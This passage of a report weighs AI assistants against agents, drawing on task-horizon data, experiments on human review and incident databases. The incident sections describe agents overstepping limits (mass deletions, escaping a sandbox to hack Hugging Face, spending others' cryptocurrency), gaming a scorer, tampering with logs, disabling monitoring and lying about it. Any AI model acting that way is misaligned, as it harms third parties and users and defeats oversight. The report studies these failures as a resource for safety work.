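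READY's example also suits review unusually well because the agent only reaches a verdict, which a clinician can correct before anyone relies on it. If an agent sends messages or changes records as it works, a review at the end cannot prevent those effects. Chatrath and colleagues allow for approvals during a run, but testing an approval rule requires running the agent again, because each intervention changes what the agent does next.

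### From half an hour to a working week

Bengio and colleagues reported that in February 2026 agents could reliably complete half-hour programming tasks. By November, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's article covers a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

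Comparing these two figures exaggerates the change, because they seem to use different standards. "Reliably" is closer to METR's 80% horizon, while METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. Cotra reported that Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours by Ord's formula, or about seven hours by the ratio found for GPT-5. Either would still be a very large improvement on half an hour.

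Progress was fast by any of these measures. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Faisal gives a more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too low.

A small reduction in an agent's per-step error rate can greatly increase the length of task it can handle. Under the compounding formula, an agent with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, while one with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show this improvement only as a rise from 99% to 99.9% correct.

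Agents did worse on tasks where success is harder to define. The Newsroom America article *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

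Agents were also less reliable in ordinary work. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described a system that could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, because a system that can carry out such tasks may not usually do so, and much real work isn't well defined.

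*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

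Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a different index, not from a METR measurement. Real requests may also be vague or impossible, which would lower any worker's success rate. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messy ones. Someone deciding how much work to leave to an agent would do better to test the agent on their own tasks than to rely on METR's horizon.

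### Better agents and larger tasks

As agents improve, their unreliability becomes a weaker reason to prefer assistants for any given task. If an agent's error rate is 1% per step, a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes raises the success rate on a 50-step task by about 30 percentage points. If the error rate is 0.1%, the same reviewer raises it from 95% to 99%. That gain may not be worth a person's time for sorting newsletters, but it could easily be for paying invoices, because the reviewer still prevents about four failures in five.

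But people may not keep giving agents the same tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave their coding agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026, while success rates generally rose. If users increase task size as fast as the horizon grows, agents fail as often as before, and each failure involves more work.

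Ord's formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. The table assumes that someone hands over work that would take a human 40 hours, in tasks of different sizes, and loses all the work in any task that fails.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Size of each task | Expected failures | Hours of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 hour | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 | 20 |
| 40 hours | 1 hour | 0.7 | 0.7 |
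| 40 hours | 8 hours | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | 0.5 | 20 |

Someone who moves from eight-hour tasks with the older agent to a single 40-hour task with the newer one will see 80% fewer failures but lose just as much work, so counting failures alone would overstate the drop in risk. Someone who uses the newer agent but keeps to eight-hour tasks would lose about a quarter as much work as before.

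When an agent fails at a long task, the lost work is often the smaller part of the harm, because larger tasks usually require wider permissions, which make a failure more damaging. Long tasks also give an agent more time to do something its user did not want. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. A lack of ability is unlikely to explain this behavior, since the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

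Users can limit these losses by dividing a long job into parts and checking each one before the next begins, which makes the agent work more like an assistant. This is easy for an inbox, where each folder is a separate job, but harder for the work that METR's long tasks represent. In repairing a complex program, for example, each fix reveals new problems, and nobody knows in advance where to pause and check.

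## Whether human supervision catches errors

An assistant is safer than an agent only if the person using it notices its mistakes before acting on them. In 2026, researchers measured how often people do this by giving them AI work that contained known errors. Most of the systems were agents, but the experiments are useful evidence about assistants too, because each included results or actions that a person had to judge, as they would an assistant's advice.

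### Hidden defects in working code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained an error but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

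One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. Their confidence averaged 4.2 to 4.3 on a five-point scale when they had fixed the defect and 3.9 to 4.1 when they had not. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

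Most of them had made some effort to check:

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop-off came early, when people reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

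In the 50-step example from the previous section, a reviewer who caught 39% of mistakes would raise the success rate from 61% to only about 74%. The 39% figure doesn't generalize, because Dissanayake and colleagues designed these defects to be hard to see, and the share that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Feedback may have helped, since the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. In ordinary work, people rarely find out so quickly what they missed.

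### Approving a day's actions

Most people who use AI agents for email or travel aren't programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

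Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others had an AI reviewer that allowed some actions and passed the rest to them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Participants | Average requests for approval | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked |
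|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| AI reviewer decides some | 44 | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who approved or rejected every action themselves spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40% of the actions that nobody had requested. In the group with an AI reviewer, the reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them.

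The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. It isn't clear why these participants approved more often than the others. They saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the approval rates aren't directly comparable.

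Some of the approvals were probably sensible. For example, 88% of the people who decided every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome. Without that action, their approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Other approvals are harder to excuse, because participants had said before the simulated day which kinds of action the agent should never take. People in the rules group still approved 24 of the agent's 56 requests to take such actions.

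Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. No real money or data was at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the session took only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. The result also weakens the case for simply making agents ask first, because real people, unlike the simulated user in AuthorizationBench, clearly don't refuse every request that goes beyond their instructions.

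### Clearer records of the agent's work

People might catch more errors if they could see more easily what the agent had done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser and records its steps and screenshots.

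In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three of the participants in those six attempts noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to its sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants did different tasks with each display, so these figures don't show which display is best. Many explained that they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, though an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page. One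 wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did."

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and tested this display with 12 new people. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in so small a group. Going by the figures, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers they saw with the new display. They were also more confident when accepting wrong answers with the new display than with the old one, at 4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

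The list relied on the agent's own account of its work, so the display showed a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. Presenting a false account more neatly may only make it more convincing, so reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the aquarium's price list.

### When people and AI do worse together

These experiments are small, but a much larger body of research also suggests that adding a person doesn't reliably improve results. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as doing worse than "either alone".

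A person can lower an AI system's accuracy by overruling it when it is right. Suppose a system judges 900 of 1,000 invoices correctly, and a reviewer then fixes 30 of the 100 mistakes but wrongly changes 60 of the correct judgements. That leaves 870 correct judgements, fewer than the system made alone but possibly more than the reviewer would have made alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining a person with an AI tended to improve performance when the person was better at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and results were better when the task was to create something. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before capable agents, and mostly tested systems that resembled assistants. As models improve at a task, a typical reviewer will probably have less to add.

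But a reviewer who is less accurate than the system on average can still prevent its most expensive errors, provided they can recognise those errors. If the 30 corrected mistakes were payments to fraudsters and the 60 unnecessary changes only delayed a payment by a day, the reviewer prevented more harm than they caused.

### How supervision could wear down the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people become worse at supervising AI the more they do it. The earlier case against fully autonomous agents, which two of them co-wrote, treated human control as an important protection.

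One argument against relying on human supervision is that an agent's users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its effects all at once, while the agent produces text faster than they can read it. Since most of the agent's requests are harmless, users get into the habit of approving them. They also get less practice at the work itself and may lose the skill they need to judge it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial automation, called it an irony of automation that machines take over the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, which they are then poorly prepared to handle.

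Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Companies often train models on signs of user approval. Tired users are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals would reward such summaries and make it even easier for later users to approve without thinking. This could happen without anyone intending it, but they present it as a possibility and do not measure it.

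The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having reviewers write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's, grouping related actions into one review, and rotating staff. A company could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

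Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Better explanations may not solve the problem, they argue, because explanations can increase misplaced trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study gives some support for this last point.

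Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, some of it on chatbots, including a study of people who wrote essays with a language model. If using AI weakens judgement in that setting, assistants have the same problem as agents. The experiment with hidden defects also gives their argument mixed support. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, which fits the idea that success makes people relax. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall improved during the session. Supervision may not have to decline if people regularly find out what they missed.

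### What users do in practice

Experiments with planted errors measure what people catch, but not how closely they check in ordinary work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. That shortcut would have missed all of Dissanayake and colleagues' hidden defects.

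Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A perfect reviewer would also accept 93% if that share of the proposed actions were fine, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The share of harmful requests that users refuse would be more useful, but Anthropic does not give it. Anthropic does say that people stop paying close attention after many requests.

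Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent tried something dangerous that its user had not authorised. The reviewer let through 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% miss rate can't be compared directly with the results for people, which look worse, because nobody has tested both on the same actions. The 52 cases come from actions that employees refused or that someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

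People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

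Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but users can interrupt too late to prevent an action, and they don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

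The same research gives two reassuring figures for agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Anthropic had Claude estimate both figures from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. For privacy reasons, its staff could not read the calls to check Claude's judgements, though they compared the method with internal data where possible.

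The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Claude judged each call separately, without seeing the whole job. A person might have reviewed the work later in a way Anthropic could not observe, and some apparently real actions were probably tests. A person counted as "involved" may not have examined the call, and may not have noticed a mistake in it even if they had.

Even though irreversible actions are rare per call, a task with 50 tool calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one if they were spread evenly. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, so people seem to supervise least where errors are likely to be hardest to spot.

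Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent responded to each user message with around ten actions and about 2,400 words. At that rate, a user who sent four messages would have to read nearly 10,000 words to follow everything.

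Users who knew the subject well delegated more and still got better results. Each of their messages set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' still ended in a success that Anthropic could verify. Anthropic had Claude rate expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so some of the link between expertise and success may be circular. The finding does agree with the experiment on hidden defects, in which programming skill mattered and experience with agents did not.

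These records come from one company and mostly concern programming. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, using 20 detailed case studies and a survey that drew 306 responses. Its main survey results cover 86 systems that organisations were already using or piloting, in fields such as finance, technology and corporate services. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their output. Developers said they had deliberately given up some capability to keep control.

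Many products that companies called agents in 2025 therefore worked somewhat like assistants. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. The survey also can't show how many errors the human checks caught. Still, a ten-step limit restricts how far a mistake can spread, even if the reviewer isn't paying close attention.

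### Supervised and driverless cars

Cars have a longer record than AI agents of operating both with and without human supervision. Driver-assistance systems steer and keep their distance while a person watches the road, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported no convincing evidence that this kind of driver assistance prevents crashes, and it found that drivers often did other things while using it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has found in its own analyses that they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An inattentive supervisor may therefore add little, and a good enough system can be safe without one. But these studies cover different vehicles on different roads, and none compares the same car with and without a supervisor. Waymo has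 also spent many years on a single task in areas it chooses, whereas a general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as sorting emails and paying invoices. People checking an AI's work may also have more time than a driver, who may have only a second to correct a moving car. A draft email, for example, can wait until somebody has read it properly.

### When the human check is real

A human check is real if the person would probably stop a harmful action, and nominal otherwise. Assistants and agents can each have either kind. Suppose an assistant lists 3,100 emails to delete, with a button that accepts them all. The user has to approve the deletion, but is unlikely to notice an airline booking among the newsletters. An agent could instead move the newsletters to a recoverable bin without asking, and ask separately about the 12 messages that mention a booking, a bill or a contract. The user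 supervises less of the agent's work, but is much more likely to stop it from deleting an important email.

The second design works better because the user has to make few decisions, sees the information needed to make them, and answers before the system does anything permanent. The user also has to know enough to recognise a problem. Most people can tell whether they still need an airline booking, but a beginner who asks for a program may be unable to judge the code. In that case, an independent test or a second reviewer with the right knowledge would protect the user better than another confirmation button.

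A company could test whether human review works by planting a few harmless errors among real requests, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and counting how many its reviewers stop. A high approval rate or a confident reviewer doesn't show whether the review works. If reviewers stop one in ten of the planted errors, the review prevents few errors but still makes the user responsible for the result.

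An assistant is safer than an agent in some ways even when its user approves its output without reading it. It can't send a thousand emails while the user is away, and an attacker who misleads it still has to get a person to act. These protections come from the assistant's limited access and the slower pace of human work. An agent with narrow permissions has some of them too.

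## Recorded agent mishaps

Experiments with tempting tasks and planted errors show how agents and their supervisors can fail, and records of real mishaps could show how often they fail and how much damage results. By late 2026, several groups had collected hundreds of reports of mishaps from users, journalists, security researchers and AI companies.

### Three collections

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, press reports and existing databases, for events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. They found 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging 115 duplicates. For each record, they could open a source and quote a passage from it. In 336 records, a generative AI system (one that produces text, code or images) took the action itself. In most of the others, an attacker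 targeted the AI, a person acted on its output, or the system was a different kind of machine, such as a self-driving car.

Only 81 of the 336 records (24%) involved actual harm to a person or organisation. Most of the rest describe weaknesses that someone demonstrated or reported before they hurt anyone. In June 2025, for instance, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no source documented harm to a customer.

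For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections that rely on media reports. They picked out 950 that seemed to involve agents, read the sources and kept 695. They defined agents broadly, so some of the incidents involve Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Amazon's Alexa or Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the 695, the user took part at every step, so the system was closer to an assistant.

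Wang and colleagues screened 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those in the two databases that met their criteria.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums about AI tools. They used a language model to look for failures in how an agent carried out its work. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The count excludes complaints that an agent simply couldn't do a task. The researchers also set the model to avoid false alarms, and in a check against human judgement it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

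### Who reports which failures

The commonest failure in each collection depends largely on who did the reporting.

| Collection | Main reporters | Commonest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Security researchers and companies | Weaknesses that somebody reported responsibly to the maker (199 of 487 records) |
| Wang and colleagues | Journalists | Systems doing more, or reaching further, than the user had understood (261 of 695 incidents); content whose origin users could not tell (224) |
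| Mittal and colleagues | Users | Running on without progress (15% of failures); ignoring an explicit instruction (13%); departing from the expected course of work (12%) |

Users often write about agents that spend an hour stuck in a loop, because this wastes their time and money. Security researchers have little reason to report such failures, and newspapers have even less. Leaks of private information, which security researchers often study, made up only 2.5% of the failures reported on Reddit.

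All three collections include agents that did more than their users asked. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had been limited to reporting what it found, the journalist would have received a list of prices.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five of the 23 types of failure. Of the 17 asked about agents that defer to the user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it, compared with only one of the 14 asked about leaks of private information. How often users had experienced a type of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (correlation 0.03), so even a very large collection of complaints is a poor guide to which failures are common. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice,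 and if they are right, those failures are the most likely to be missing from every collection.

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 types of failure and found all 12 at both low and high autonomy. They conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more than its type. For example, an undetected error might be an invented quotation in a report at low autonomy, or a faulty login check that an agent puts into 170 applications at high autonomy. However, they derived the 12 types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy systems, which makes it less surprising that they added no new types for the high-autonomy cases.

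Two types of incident occurred mostly at one level of autonomy. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see the problem but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. Of the 54 incidents in which users became unhealthily dependent on the system, 49 involved low autonomy. These counts fit the idea that agents leave people less time to step in, while assistants can do harm through long conversations. The counts don't show which is worse, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from their size.

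### A misleading link with autonomy

Kumar and colleagues coded 336 registry records by how independently each system had acted. The share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but this comparison is misleading because the records include researchers' demonstrations and weaknesses reported to the maker. The last column of the table leaves these out, keeping only real-world attacks or attempts and failures that happened without an attacker.

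| How independently the system acted | Records with harm, all sources | Records with harm, real-world events only |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| A person approved important steps | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 |

Almost all the assistant records come from researchers who found a weakness and reported or demonstrated it, which rarely harms anyone. More than half of the fully autonomous records describe real-world events, which people seldom report unless someone was harmed. Without the demonstrations and reported weaknesses, most records at every level of autonomy involve harm, and too few assistant records remain for a comparison.

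Even the last column gives only the share of reported events that did harm, which is different from the chance that using a system will do harm. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn against treating any of their figures as a measure of risk. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could have affected what they collected.

The overall figure of 24% also depends on which sources are included. One security research website was the main source for 75 of the 336 records. Without them the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

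### An emptied inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed AI alignment work at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers. She wrote on social media that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had followed that instruction for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so much larger that OpenClaw had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text its model could read at once, and it lost the instruction to wait in the process.

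The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Yue had told OpenClaw to act as an assistant, but it still had permission to delete emails, so it needed her approval only while the instruction was in the model's context. If the harness had blocked deletion until she pressed a button, condensing the conversation would not have removed that safeguard. The weeks of success on the practice inbox were poor evidence that the setup was safe, because that inbox was too small to trigger the fault.

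The case is well known partly because of Yue's job. Newspapers would be unlikely to report on an accountant who lost 200 emails in the same way, so the incident would probably be missing from both databases that Wang and colleagues used.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on all changes, despite repeated instructions to leave everything alone. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. A user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.

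In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The agent had inherited an engineer's access, which let it make the change without the second person's approval that Amazon normally required. Amazon blamed the way people had set up the access, not the AI. But as in the other cases, the damage required both a bad decision by the agent and permissions broad enough to carry it out.

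### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had relaxed their usual safeguards to see what they were capable of, but it meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions by setting up a message board and reaching the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

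The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Agents running an unreleased model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Each of the test's 898 tasks required them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating, but they carried on attacking because they had read online that the scoring program checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check,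 so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but continued because the attack might lead to a solution.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that within four hours the agents had developed a method of cheating on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring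 program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message on an improvised board dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such messages later that month. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert led the company to investigate and discover its own part in the incident, which it called a "warning shot".

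California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Kolt had expected courts to struggle to decide what people could have foreseen an agent doing. What one team saw in May could become important in deciding whether this attack was foreseeable.

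An assistant could not have done this, because each step required access to other computers. The harmed company had no part in the test, so it could not have protected itself by being careful or by withholding consent. This is strong evidence that capable agents can do serious damage without anyone intending it.

This is much weaker evidence about the agents that customers use, because these agents worked with reduced safeguards and unusually large amounts of computing power, on tasks that some of them may have had no way to solve. OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced similar cheating, which became more common during the run. A company could correct that training without giving up agents.

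### A breach that Australia learned of late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

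The delay affects any count of such events. Even a perfect search of public sources in July or August would not have found this breach, although it had already happened and involved a national government.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four similar cases from June, three of which OpenAI did not discover until August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked its request. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in the model's written reasoning. An automated grader of the model's work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem.

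OpenAI did not name the government website, so anyone compiling incidents in October couldn't tell from its disclosure whether this was the Medicare breach or a separate incident.

### A British test that reached a stranger

The UK AI Security Institute had an accident in July 2026 while testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute says no harm resulted.

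The model may have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. The Institute tested this explanation by replaying the scenario, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the Institute asked about such an attack in a separate conversation, the model often answered that it would be harmful. A similar mismatch between answers and actions appeared in the models that refused in text while making forbidden tool calls.

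Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they more often said they were being tested, so the improvement may not fully carry over to real use. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

This happened once, under conditions that Anthropic's customers would not normally have. Like the break-in at Hugging Face, it shows that testing an agent can put people outside the test at risk. Testing a chatbot without tools is much less risky for them, because its output stays with the tester.

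### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI began to publish such cases regularly only after outsiders had found one. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for ten years. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki to exchange messages. The company admitted it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

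Eleven days later, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes the reports. In one, a model left notes telling itself to feel no obligation to be subservient. In another, agents made up earnings figures for a county in California after failing to find the real ones.

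OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model being tested spent cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet after classing the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

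Other companies' agents have behaved in similar ways. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions:

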